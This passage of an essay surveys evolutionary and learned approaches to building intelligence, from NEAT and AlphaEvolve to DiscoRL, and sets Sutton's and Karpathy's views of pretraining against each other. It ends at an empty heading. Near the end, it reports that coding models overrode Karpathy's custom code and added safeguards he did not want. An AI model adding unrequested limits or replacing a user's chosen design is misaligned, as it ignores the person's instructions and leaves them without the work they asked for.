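Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist who began working on neuroevolution in 1999, doubts that engineers can extract the brain's mechanisms while ignoring how they arose. In *The Case for Evolution in Engineering Brains*, Stanley (2013) argued that reproducing the subtleties of real neural organisation may partly require "the delicate hand of evolution". That short statement offers no evidence, but he explains his reasons in O'Reilly's *Neuroevolution*. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network's connections but doesn't determine which neurons are connected. In most AI research a person chooses those connections, while in nature they evolved.

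Stanley also calls neuroevolution the only branch of AI with a proof of concept, because brains did evolve. But natural selection had far more candidates and time than any program has, so the evolution of brains doesn't show that a small population of simulated networks will evolve into anything close to one.

Jeff Clune, who worked with Stanley at Uber, proposed a broader approach in 2019, called AI-generating algorithms. He wanted to automate the search for architectures, learning rules and the environments in which machines learn. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence*, he thought this was probably the fastest path to AGI. Most researchers were designing the building blocks by hand, and he saw no clear way to combine them all into a general intelligence.

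### How NEAT grows a network

The first neuroevolution programs, in the 1980s, changed only a neural network's weights. To make a simulated robot walk, a researcher would choose the network's connections, create perhaps 100 copies with random weights and let each copy control the robot. Most would make the robot flail, but a few would make it limp further than the rest. The program would copy those few, make small changes to the copies' weights and repeat the cycle. Each network's weights stayed fixed while it controlled the robot, so all the learning happened between generations.

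Stanley and his doctoral adviser, Risto Miikkulainen, designed an algorithm called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) that also lets networks grow. It works as follows:

1. Start with very simple networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs. Each connection has a gene, which records the two neurons it joins and its weight.
2. Score every network on the task.
3. Mutate the better ones. Most mutations change weights, but some add a connection between two neurons. Others add a neuron in the middle of an existing connection, replacing it with two. One of these gets a weight of 1 and the other keeps the old weight, so the network's behaviour changes little at first.
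4. Give each new connection gene the next number in a running count. Descendants inherit the number along with the gene.
5. Combine pairs of parents by lining up genes that have the same number. The child gets each matching gene from either parent at random, and gets the unmatched genes from the parent with the higher score.
6. Sort the networks into species by similarity, and give each species a share of the next generation in proportion to its average score.

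The numbers solve a problem with crossover, the combining of two parents' genes. Suppose two networks have the same two neurons, A and B, but in opposite orders. Taking the first neuron from one parent and the second from the other can produce a child with two copies of A and no B. NEAT lines up genes by their origin instead of their position, so it doesn't match A with B.

Species protect new structures, which usually make a network worse until later mutations adjust the weights around them. In slightly simplified form, NEAT measures the distance between two networks as

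δ = c₁ × U ÷ N + c₂ × W,

where U is the number of unmatched genes, N is the number of genes in the larger network, W is the average difference between the weights of matching genes, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that the user chooses. Networks closer than a certain distance belong to the same species. Suppose that 80 networks of an old design average 10 points and ten of a new design average 8. In the next generation of 90, the old species gets 90 × 10 ÷ 18 = 50 places and the new one gets 40. If only the ten best networks could reproduce, the new design might disappear at once.

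NEAT set records at balancing poles on a simulated cart, and physicists used it to help estimate the mass of the top quark, a subatomic particle. In such uses it searches over both the structure and the weights of a neural network, but people still supply the inputs, the outputs and the score, and usually a simulator.

### Direct and indirect encoding

NEAT uses a direct encoding, in which every connection has its own gene. A network with as many connections as a human brain would need 100 trillion genes, and about as many mutations to add them. Even at one new connection per second, this would take about three million years. That is far too long, though Stanley exaggerates when he writes that the sun would burn out first.

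An indirect encoding describes a large network with a small number of genes, as a real genome must. Stanley and his colleagues developed one called HyperNEAT, which evolves a small network that takes the positions of two neurons and returns the weight of the connection between them. Running this small network for every pair of neurons produces the large one. Shuvaev and colleagues later used their g-network in much the same way, but trained it by gradient descent. HyperNEAT produced networks with up to millions of connections. It was especially good at making robots walk, because regular wiring suits the regular movements of legs.

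*Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (Granier, Wilmes and colleagues, 2026) proposes an indirect encoding based on cortical cell types. Its example has ten areas, each with ten cell types and 100 neurons of each type, or 10,000 neurons in total. Listing every possible connection at one bit each takes 10,000² = 10⁸ bits. Recording only which types connect, and how, takes 20,000 bits. If every pair of areas also follows one of four standard patterns, the whole description takes 1,000 bits. These figures follow from the paper's formulas, although the totals it prints are higher.

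### When a higher score leads nowhere

A good encoding doesn't help if the fitness function rewards the wrong candidates. Stanley and his student Joel Lehman tested this on simulated robots that had to find their way out of a maze. When they selected the robots that got closest to the exit, measured in a straight line, evolution found a way out in 3 of 40 runs, because robots kept driving into dead ends near the exit. Then they ignored the exit and selected the robots whose behaviour differed most from that of earlier ones. This method, called novelty search, succeeded in 39 of 40 runs.

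The result matters for the idea that an engineer could speed up evolution with a series of intelligence tests, because a test that measures progress towards the goal can eliminate a candidate that is doing badly now but would lead to something better. Selecting for novelty is not a general solution. A small maze allows few kinds of behaviour, whereas a program could keep failing at mathematics in new ways indefinitely.

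In 2019 Stanley, Clune and two colleagues evolved the tasks as well as the robots. Their program, POET, made obstacle courses for two-legged walkers and sometimes moved a walker to a different course. One walker had learned to cross flat ground while dragging a knee. On a course with stumps it had to learn to walk upright, and it was much faster when it returned to flat ground. POET could only build courses from hills, trenches and stumps, and people had supplied the walkers' bodies and the physics.

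### De Garis's artificial brain

In the 1990s Hugo de Garis, a researcher at the ATR laboratories in Kyoto, set out to evolve an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. He and his colleagues commissioned a computer that could evolve small networks directly in its circuits, far faster than ordinary computers could. They later planned to evolve about 64,000 modules of roughly 1,000 neurons each and join them into a brain for a robot kitten.

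The search designed only the inside of each module. People had to decide what each module should do, write a fitness function for it and connect it to the others. One person doing one module a day would need about 175 years. De Garis moved to Starlab, a Belgian laboratory that went bankrupt in 2001, and the project never produced a brain for the kitten.

The project ended when it did because it lost funding, but the plan also had two deeper problems. Faster hardware sped up each search, but it didn't make it easier to specify what thousands of parts of a brain are for. Modules that had each passed their own test also might not work together. Natural selection avoided both problems because it acted on whole animals, but that took an enormous amount of computation.

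### OpenAI's evolution strategies

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI used an evolutionary method to train networks to play Atari games and control simulated bodies. People chose the architecture, and the search covered only the weights. Each round, the program made many copies of the network, added small random changes to every weight, and scored the copies. It then moved the original weights towards the changes that had scored well:

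θ ← θ + α ÷ (nσ) × Σ Fᵢεᵢ.

Here θ stands for all the weights, εᵢ for the random changes in copy i, Fᵢ for that copy's score, n for the number of copies, σ for the size of the changes and α for the step size.

OpenAI's method is closer to gradient descent than to breeding, because it estimates a slope from trials. The loss for a wing's tilt was (a − 4)², and its slope at 10 degrees was 12. Someone who didn't know the formula could try 9 and 11 degrees, get losses of 25 and 49, and divide the difference by the two degrees between them, which also gives 12. With millions of weights, the estimate is very noisy, so the method needs a lot of trials.

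O'Reilly reports that the method matched more conventional reinforcement learning on a range of tasks. Its main advantage was that computers working in parallel had to exchange little more than their scores. With 1,440 processor cores, it taught a simulated humanoid to walk in about ten minutes. On Atari, it needed roughly three to ten times as much play as a standard method but could finish in an hour instead of a day. That trade is worthwhile when the simulator takes little computing power to run, but the method isn't a way to find a new kind of brain.

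### Evolving learning rules from simple operations

AutoML-Zero, a 2020 project by Esteban Real and colleagues at Google, searched for the learning algorithm itself. Each candidate was a short program with three parts, which set up its memory, made a prediction and learned from the correct answer. All three parts started empty. Mutations inserted, removed or altered instructions from a list of 65 basic mathematical operations, such as adding numbers or multiplying matrices. The search repeatedly took a small sample of candidates, added a mutated copy of the best one to the population and discarded the population's oldest candidate.

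The task was to tell apart two kinds of object in shrunken photographs. The search first found simple linear methods, then gradient descent, then a two-layer network trained by backpropagation. Later it added known refinements, such as averaging the weights over time. The search found backpropagation without having it in the list of operations, but people had supplied matrix multiplication, the division into three parts and a task with correct answers. Even with this help, programs that could solve a trivial task were sometimes as rare as one in a trillion. The best evolved programs beat simple hand-designed networks of similar size, but they were far worse than the best image classifiers of 2020.

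In 2021, Jakob Jordan, Maximilian Schmidt and colleagues evolved equations for how connections should change in networks that communicate in pulses, as most neurons do. eLife's *Can AI learn to adapt?* summarises the work. The networks faced three tasks. In one, they had to spot a repeating pattern without feedback; in another, they received rewards; and in the third, they were told how far their behaviour was from the target. The search found a working rule for each task. The researchers had built the networks and chosen which quantities the equations could use, so the search only had to find how to combine those quantities.

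Granier and colleagues show how much such choices can reduce a search. They fixed two types of model neuron and two types of connection, arranged the areas in a strict order, and ran the signals forwards and then backwards. Their evolutionary search only had to find the wiring between the cell types. Using 32 small networks per generation, it found a circuit that performs a version of backpropagation. In a larger network, this circuit classified points on a simple two-dimensional pattern with 96 per cent accuracy, about as well as an ordinary network.

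Granier and colleagues conclude that someone who had these parts but didn't know backpropagation could have discovered it by evolutionary search. That is true, but they had already used the same parts to build a backpropagation circuit by hand. There were 12 possible links between types, with four within an area, four forwards and four backwards. If each link within an area could be absent or take either of two forms, and every other link could only be present or absent, there were 3⁴ × 2⁴ × 2⁴ = 20,736 possible circuits, few enough for a computer to try them all. Nobody knows which parts to hold fixed for the real cortex, and choosing them is most of the work.

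### The reinforcement-learning rule of 2025

The best example of a machine-discovered learning rule comes from Google DeepMind. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe a rule called DiscoRL, which they published in Nature. Earlier rules for reinforcement learning specify what an agent (the program that learns to act) should predict, such as future reward in temporal-difference learning. A DiscoRL agent makes extra predictions to which nobody has given a meaning. A second network, the meta-network, looks at the agent's predictions and rewards and produces its loss. The researchers discovered the rule as follows:

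1. They gave the meta-network random weights, so at first it was a random and useless rule.
2. They created a large population of agents, each in its own environment, such as an Atari game.
3. Each agent played, and adjusted its weights to reduce the loss that the shared meta-network gave it.
4. They measured how well the agents then performed, and calculated how each weight in the meta-network would have to change to improve that performance. This is the meta-gradient.
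5. They changed the meta-network accordingly and repeated the process.

Oh and colleagues could then fix the meta-network and use it to train new agents. They discovered one version, Disco57, on a standard set of 57 Atari games. For Disco103 they added the environments of two harder benchmarks, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They tested Disco57 on those two benchmarks, and both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which had not been used to discover either version. They report that DiscoRL beat the best existing methods or was competitive with them on several benchmarks. It also worked for agents with many more weights than those used in its discovery. Some of the predictions anticipated large rewards, and others anticipated how undecided the agent would soon be about its actions.

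*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* had already shown in 2020 that this was possible on a smaller scale. It searched for a complete rule, including what to predict, in toy environments, and the rule it found also worked on Atari games. The main advance in 2025 was that a discovered rule could compete with the best ones people had written.

*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports that discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips, or about 14 years on one core. At the chips' peak speed, this would be about 3 × 10²² FLOP, so the real figure is lower. Training Grok 4 took more than 10,000 times as much computation. By Cotra's estimates, evolution performed 3 × 10²² FLOP in three thousandths of a second. People can reuse the rule without repeating the computation that discovered it.

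The search may also come to need less computation. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), Disco57 reached its best reported rule after about 34.2 billion steps of play. A smaller project that followed the same procedure, with generated games instead of Atari, used about 150 times fewer: 224.8 million steps in all, of which 181.8 million trained the agents and the rest measured their performance. But its agents received short lists of numbers instead of images, and the researchers didn't establish that the agents had stopped improving by the end of training.

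### Whether DiscoRL refutes the claim that people design learning rules

People no longer design every good learning rule, since DiscoRL's was learned automatically. This also weakens Byrnes's argument that search is slow. Picking the best of 1,000 candidates yields only about 10 bits of information per round, whereas a meta-gradient indicates which way to change every weight in the meta-network. Testing a rule on agents in simple games also reveals fairly quickly whether it is working.

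But people designed most of the system around the rule. They wrote the backpropagation that adjusts the agents' weights and the similar procedure that adjusts the meta-network. They also designed the agents' architecture, chose the environments and decided that a higher score was better. Strictly speaking, the search discovered a loss function, and gradient descent still determines how the weights change in response to it.

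Byrnes predicted only that the first AGI wouldn't come from an automatic search that does most of the design and produces a machine that works without the search. A search that finds a rule for learning video games can't refute that prediction. To refute it, a search would have to find the learning rule of a much more general machine, and people would have to design less of the rest of that machine.

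DiscoRL is also weak evidence for evolution in particular, because it had a population but no mutation or selection of rules. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, complained that researchers had hardly compared the ways of discovering such rules. Two alternatives are to evolve a network that serves as the rule and to have a language model propose the rule as code, which has the advantage that people can read it.

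### Language models that propose the mutations

In an evolutionary search over programs, a language model can propose much better mutations than random changes. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, traces the method to Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which used a model to rewrite small functions. FunSearch's best-known result was a large cap set, a set of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three on a line. Only 4 of 140 runs found it.

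Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a successor that can work on whole programs. The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

1. It chooses a good program from its database.
2. It puts that program into a prompt, along with the problem and instructions to improve it.
3. A language model suggests changes to the code. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a slower one supplies better ones.
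4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. AlphaEvolve stores the result, and later prompts draw on the best programs.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve also divides its programs among several "islands", which evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best programs. Like NEAT's division into species, this stops one early success from taking over.

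In one experiment, AlphaEvolve searched for better ways to multiply matrices. People supplied a way to check the answers and the skeleton of a program that searches for such methods by gradient descent. AlphaEvolve evolved this program through 15 mutations, and it found a method that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49.

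Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in 20 per cent. At Google, it made one of the calculations used to train the Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which shortened training by 1 per cent, so that calculation must have taken only about a twentieth of the training time. These gains are useful, but they were made in small parts of a system that people had designed.

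By May 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve in chip design. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports gains in other fields, such as 30 per cent fewer errors in detecting genetic variants. It also reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's cache, which had previously taken people months. AlphaEvolve became generally available to Google's cloud customers in July, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). The companies that report these gains also sell or use the product, but many of the mathematical results are easy to check.

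The short running times leave out some of the human work. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically provides the evaluator, or fitness function. Writing a good one can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months adjusting their goals and scores until AlphaEvolve gave them valid solutions.

### Using them to find learning rules

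Several groups have applied these systems to learning algorithms. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to search for algorithms that learn to play games with several players. The search started with standard algorithms that people had written. The evaluator ran each new version on a few games and measured how much a perfect opponent could gain against the strategy that version learned.

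*RLDISCOVER* (2026) starts from three well-known reinforcement-learning algorithms and reports that some evolved versions complete tasks at which the originals fail. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) instead bans the standard mechanisms to force the language model to try unusual ones. The resulting learning rules were competitive on several benchmarks, but only after a further search tuned their settings.

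Banning standard mechanisms is a better test of whether such a search can find something new, but it can't make the search independent of human designs. The language model was trained on text about reinforcement learning, and it can combine ideas from papers that never mention the banned methods. AutoML-Zero's mutations contained no such knowledge, so its rediscovery of backpropagation depended less on human designs, though the newer systems produce more useful algorithms.

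### What the programs gain as they evolve

A higher score doesn't show that a system has invented a new algorithm. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, on problems in mathematics and competitive programming. The most common change was adjusting numerical settings. About 30 per cent of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, and such repeats became more common over time in 118 runs.

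Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and tuned only their numerical constants, using an ordinary optimisation method with 24 trials per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. Most of the later evolution in these runs was therefore an inefficient way to adjust a few constants. The winning programs were only about four to six generations from the start, and most of the other attempts produced nothing useful.

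They didn't study AlphaEvolve itself, and its 15 mutations for matrix multiplication suggest that it can sometimes build on its own ideas for longer. But much of the evolutionary machinery may be unnecessary. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that uses islands and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single script without islands or a database of programs. It broke ten records for packing circles for $28, although its starting program already contained good optimisation methods.

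### Informed and blind mutations

Blind mutation changes a program without regard to its purpose. Changing one random character usually stops a program from running, and changing one random instruction usually makes it worse. A language model might instead replace an average with a median because a few extreme values were distorting the result, a fix that appears in the human-written code it was trained on. When Pelleriti and colleagues gave models the prompts that had led to 36 improvements, the models almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically ran and reached a median of 76 per cent of the original score.

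Suppose that one random mutation in a million improves a program, but that one in a hundred does when a language model proposes the mutations. Fifteen successive improvements would take about 15 million random trials, or 1,500 trials with the model. These rates are illustrative, and each of the 1,500 trials takes more computation because it requires running the model. The comparison also leaves out the computation used to train the model and the work of the people who wrote the code it learned from.

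Pelleriti and colleagues found direct signs of that inheritance. The edits most likely to raise a score were those that called an outside software library, which gives the program methods that people had already written and tested. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 104 such edits and automatic labelling was unreliable for this category.

Language models now do some of the work of Turing's experimenter, who would trace a weakness to its cause and fix it. When a model is wrong about the cause, the evaluator rejects the change. Combining a model with an evaluator therefore works better than asking a model once for the best program it can write.

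### Why this doesn't repeat natural history

Evolutionary searches on human-designed parts can use aids that natural selection lacked, such as a language model to suggest mutations, matrix multiplication provided by engineers, and a separate score for each ability. Even AutoML-Zero, whose programs started empty, had a clear task and an immediate score. The success of these searches therefore doesn't reduce the computation needed to simulate natural history. That computation isn't a reason to doubt the searches either, because they leave out nearly everything that requires it.

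Evolutionary searches over human-designed parts depend on a test that a computer can run quickly and many times. Such a test is easy to provide for matrix multiplication and fairly easy for video games. It is much harder for general intelligence, because testing a candidate could take as long as Byrnes expects, and a shorter test might favour candidates that never get much better. Clune proposes letting the search create the tests too, but people still designed POET's hills and stumps, knowing in advance that they wanted something to walk.

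## Training on human text, which neither copies nor evolves a brain

An evolutionary search for general intelligence lacks a quick way to test its candidates. Language models get one from human writing, because each word in a text tests how well the model can predict it from the words before. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, repeats this test trillions of times:

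1. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words.
2. The model reads some tokens and gives a probability to every token that could come next.
3. If it gave the actual next token a probability of p, its loss is −log₂ p bits.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

If the text is "The capital of France is Paris", a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 25 per cent has a loss of 2 bits on that word, and one that gives it 50 per cent has a loss of 1 bit. Both knowledge and skills lower the loss. No model can memorise the product of every pair of numbers, so the best way to predict what follows "17 × 24 =" is to learn to multiply.

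The person who wrote "408" worked it out with neurons, but the text contains only the answer and perhaps some working, so gradient descent has to find a separate way to produce it. In Marr's terms, the text shows what the writer's computation achieved and sometimes part of the algorithm, but nothing about the hardware. Pretraining therefore imitates people's behaviour without copying the mechanism that produced it.

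Training on human text also doesn't repeat the search that produced that mechanism. Training Grok 4 took about 200 trillion times less computation than Cotra's estimate for evolution. But this reduction depends on text written by evolved and educated people, and the training figure includes neither their evolution nor their schooling.

### Sutton's case for learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who published the general account of temporal-difference learning in 1988, thinks language models are the wrong path to intelligence. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released in September 2025, he argued that they learn what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen. An animal does something, sees the result and adjusts. A language model can predict how a user will reply, but its weights don't change if the user says something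 else.

Sutton also argues that intelligence requires a goal. A reward makes some actions better than others, so a learner can find out whether its first beliefs were right. He thinks predicting text provides no such standard, so he doesn't accept that pretraining gives a model prior knowledge that experience can then correct.

Patel pointed out that companies now train language models further by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with right and wrong answers. Sutton granted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. He thinks the physical world is different, though, because people can calculate the consequences of a mathematical step but have to observe those of an action. The difference is real, but it limits his objection to tasks where nobody can check the machine's answer on a computer.

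His model of intelligence is the squirrel, which learns about the world without anyone showing it the correct movements. He thinks that someone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding a person, and that language is a thin layer on top. Even schoolchildren get less instruction than it seems. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he says a teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but not which muscles to move to pronounce it.

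Patel replied by citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on culture. Hunting seals in the Arctic involves so many steps, from making bait to preparing the meat safely, that nobody could reason them all out, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton agreed but considered imitation a small addition to trial and error. Brooks made much the same bet, and the success of language models counts against both.

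Sutton's other argument comes from the history of AI. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* held that methods that make good use of more computation eventually beat methods that depend on human knowledge. For example, AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself, was better than AlphaGo, which started from human games. Sutton expects language models to lose in the same way to machines that learn from experience, because the supply of human text is finite.

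That may well happen. But Patel points out in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that AlphaGo could already beat the best human players. A method can reach human level first and still lose to a better one later.

### Karpathy's "crappy evolution"

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, disputes the example of the squirrel in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He points out that a zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. It could not do this if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement-learning program does. He concludes that evolution gives an animal's brain a powerful starting point, that much of what people call learning is the brain maturing, and that most of the rest adjusts something that already works.

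Artificial networks with billions of weights need a starting point too. Engineers get one by training on text from the internet rather than by rerunning evolution, which is why Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". He thinks it produces ghosts, imperfect replicas distilled from human documents, rather than animals. Further training might make ghosts more like animals, or they might remain as different from animals as planes are from birds.

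The zebra, like Zador's newborn colt, is good evidence that animals don't learn to run from scratch. It is weaker evidence that an animal's brain resembles a pretrained network. If Byrnes is right, inborn circuits in the brainstem could control the zebra's first steps while the connections in its cortex were still random, whereas pretraining adjusts weights throughout the network.

### Whether evolution supplied knowledge or a way to learn

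Patel raised a similar difficulty in October 2025, in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy*. The genome is too small to list the brain's synapses, so evolution must have found an algorithm that lets each animal acquire knowledge during its life. Pretraining puts the knowledge in directly. He gave the size of the genome as three gigabytes, and the correct figure of 0.8 gigabytes makes his point stronger. A language model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each holds

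70 × 10⁹ × 16 = 1.1 × 10¹² bits,

about 175 times as much as the genome.

Karpathy agreed that the objection had force, but answered that during pretraining a model both learns facts and develops general procedures. One of these procedures is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples, which Byrnes's critics had pointed to in GPT-3. Karpathy suspects that the facts hold models back by leading them to rely on memory. As a direction for research, he would like to remove much of that knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods.

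Karpathy describes an experiment that shows how a network can acquire a way to learn. Researchers gave a network pairs of numbers that lay on a line, followed by a new number whose partner it had to predict. If the pairs are 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 4 and 9, for example, the partner of 6 is 13. After training on many such lists, the network could work out a new line from example pairs. The researchers found signs that its layers were carrying out something like gradient descent. Karpathy thinks language models may do this too, but he says nobody knows.

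So pretraining resembles evolution more than Patel's objection implies, because both can produce a learner. Byrnes conceded something similar about GPT-3. But evolution had no texts by intelligent authors to imitate, and a model that learns from such texts gets examples of reasoning as well as facts. Pretraining is therefore a substitute for evolution's result, and isn't evidence of how hard it would be to get that result without people.

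### Why imitation helps reinforcement learning

Patel compares human text to fossil fuel, an analogy he takes from a talk by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. Both are in limited supply, but people could not have gone from water wheels to solar panels without fossil fuel. He claims that a model that has first imitated people can then learn tasks from experience that it could never have learned from experience alone.

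Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose that solving a problem takes 20 steps, with ten options at each, and that the learner gets a reward only if every step is right. Random choices succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts, so a beginner would never get a reward to learn from. A pretrained model that chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time succeeds in

0.8²⁰ ≈ 1.2 per cent

of attempts. A hundred attempts would give it about one success, and reinforcement learning can start from there.

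Karpathy saw the first of these situations at OpenAI, where he worked on a program meant to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He told Patel that the project came far too early, because a program that presses keys at random hardly ever earns a reward. Developers now build such agents on top of language models. This is good evidence against Sutton's claim that imitation is the wrong place to start, at least for computer work.

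Reinforcement learning remains a slow way to acquire information even with this help. An attempt may be tens of thousands of tokens long, but the training signal indicates only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit. The usual method then reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including the mistaken ones. Karpathy compares this to "sucking supervision through a straw". A person would review the solution and decide which parts had worked.

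### What networks of simple units can do

Loeb's argument holds only if intelligence depends on the intricate biology of the brain. A transformer has none of that biology, so its abilities directly test that premise.

In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, by each solving five of the six problems. Sutton complains that nobody can tell whether a language model is generalising, because nobody knows everything it was trained on. That is less of a problem here because the questions were new, although the models had probably been trained on solutions to similar ones. The result doesn't show that the models could choose a worthwhile problem or work on one for months, and contest answers are unusually easy to mark.

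AlphaEvolve's new solutions to open mathematical problems go further beyond imitation, because its training text can't have contained them. But they don't show that its language model can evaluate its own programs, since a separate evaluator rejects the bad ones.

Even Sutton accepts that the models have mastered language. He told Sequoia Capital that this was an "amazing scientific breakthrough" which nobody had anticipated, but estimated that language makes up only 20 to 25 per cent of intelligence. He gave no way to measure that share, though his point that fluent language isn't the whole of intelligence doesn't depend on the number.

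The brain's particular wiring is therefore not necessary for mathematics, programming or language. But people wrote the text the models learned from, so the models don't show that a machine could have acquired these abilities without brains. Someone who still thinks the wiring matters has to name abilities that the models lack. The best candidates are learning from little data, continuing to learn after release, and working reliably in unfamiliar situations.

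### How much text a model needs compared with a child

Children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words. In 2023, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* estimated that large language models typically needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words and still did worse than people on many tests. Meta's Llama 3 has since trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to Patel. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is more than 100,000 times as many words as a child learns from. The comparison is a little unfair, because Llama 3 also learned about law, chemistry and programming.

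The BabyLM Challenge makes a fairer comparison. In this contest, held every year since 2023, entrants try to train the best language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced that the fourth round adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

Most of the contest's grammar tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys to the cabinet are missing" and "The keys to the cabinet is missing". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, September 2026) reviewed the results of the first three rounds and related studies. It found that models trained on a realistic amount and kind of text generally fall short of people.

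Making the text more like what a child hears had mixed effects. The winner of the second round was trained on equal parts of the contest's own collection, educational web pages and synthetic text. Only about 10 per cent of the total was speech addressed to children. The 2025 winner among models trained on 10 million words used no such speech. It was trained to fill in hidden words, and words it already predicted well were hidden less often. Presenting simple sentences first, as a parent might, hasn't reliably helped, but choosing the order according to the model's progress has worked better.

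The contest gives models some advantages over children. Most of the models that Bazin and colleagues reviewed were trained on their text three to ten times, and ten passes through 100 million words amount to a billion words. The organisers introduced a limit of ten passes in 2025, but *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that the rules don't limit computation. The tests may also be too easy, because they let models compare two sentences, while a person can judge one sentence without seeing the alternative. But a child can see what people are talking about, and adults respond to what the child says.

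These results make it unlikely that children learn faster just because they hear better sentences. Their advantage could come from inborn constraints on grammar, from sight and conversation, or from the many specific rewards that Marblestone suspects, but a text-only contest can't show which.

### Learning after release

An employee keeps learning on the job, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. Patel remarks that every mammal can learn continually, while hardly any animal can do the mathematics that models do. Sutton thinks machines need to learn continually because the world is too big for anyone to teach them everything in advance. For instance, no training text contains the preferences of next year's clients.

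A model can still use whatever is in its context window, the text it can read at one time. Karpathy compares this window to working memory, and the knowledge in the model's weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. A model asked about a book gives a roughly correct answer, but it does much better when given the relevant chapter. According to Patel, the Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights has about 0.07 bits of storage for each token of its training text, but about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context window, roughly 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage rather than learning, since no single word contains 320 kilobytes of information.

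The context window is empty at the start of each new conversation. Karpathy suggests that people transfer the day's experiences into long-term memory while they sleep, and that models lack an equivalent. Companies can retrain a model on what its users did, as Sutton's business partner Khurram Javed acknowledges the coding company Cursor does. But Cursor combines data from many users, and Javed wants to be able to teach his own copy something specific.

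The main obstacle is forgetting. If engineers update the whole network on one new example, they damage what it already knows. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this is "totally curable". He would give every weight wᵢ its own step size, ηᵢ, instead of using one for all:

wᵢ ← wᵢ − ηᵢ · ∂L/∂wᵢ.

Suppose two weights both have a slope of 5. If old knowledge depends on the first weight, its step size might be 0.0001, so it moves by only 0.0005. The second weight has a step size of 0.1, so it moves by 0.5 and encodes the new lesson. The network would have to learn the step sizes as well as the weights. Sutton would also keep adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training uses up the variety that a network starts with.

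Javed says this won't work on an existing language model, because the network has to learn its step sizes from the beginning. He and Sutton have founded a company, Oak Lab, to develop the idea, and hope to succeed within a couple of years. They have published an algorithm that adds the random units, but they haven't yet shown that the whole method works in a large general-purpose model.

### Uneven reliability

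Language models can solve Olympiad problems and still fail at work that looks easier. Karpathy told Patel that coding models had helped very little with nanochat, his program of about 8,000 lines that covers every stage of building a simple chatbot. He had written his own method for combining the calculations of eight chips, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard one. They also added safeguards he didn't want and used outdated commands. They helped much more with routine code and with translating a program he understood into a language he knew less well.

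His explanation is that the models have memorised too many typical programs and struggle with an unusual one. Sutton gives a more general explanation, that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems in the training data but nothing in the method favours a solution that will also work elsewhere. Patel replied that models had gone from failing at basic arithmetic to solving a wide range of Olympiad problems, which looks like better generalisation.

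Karpathy's experience comes from one project in October 2025, using models that are now a year old. It illustrates uneven ability well, but it can't show that the weakness is permanent or that a more brainlike network would avoid it.

### Brainlike parts or more engineering

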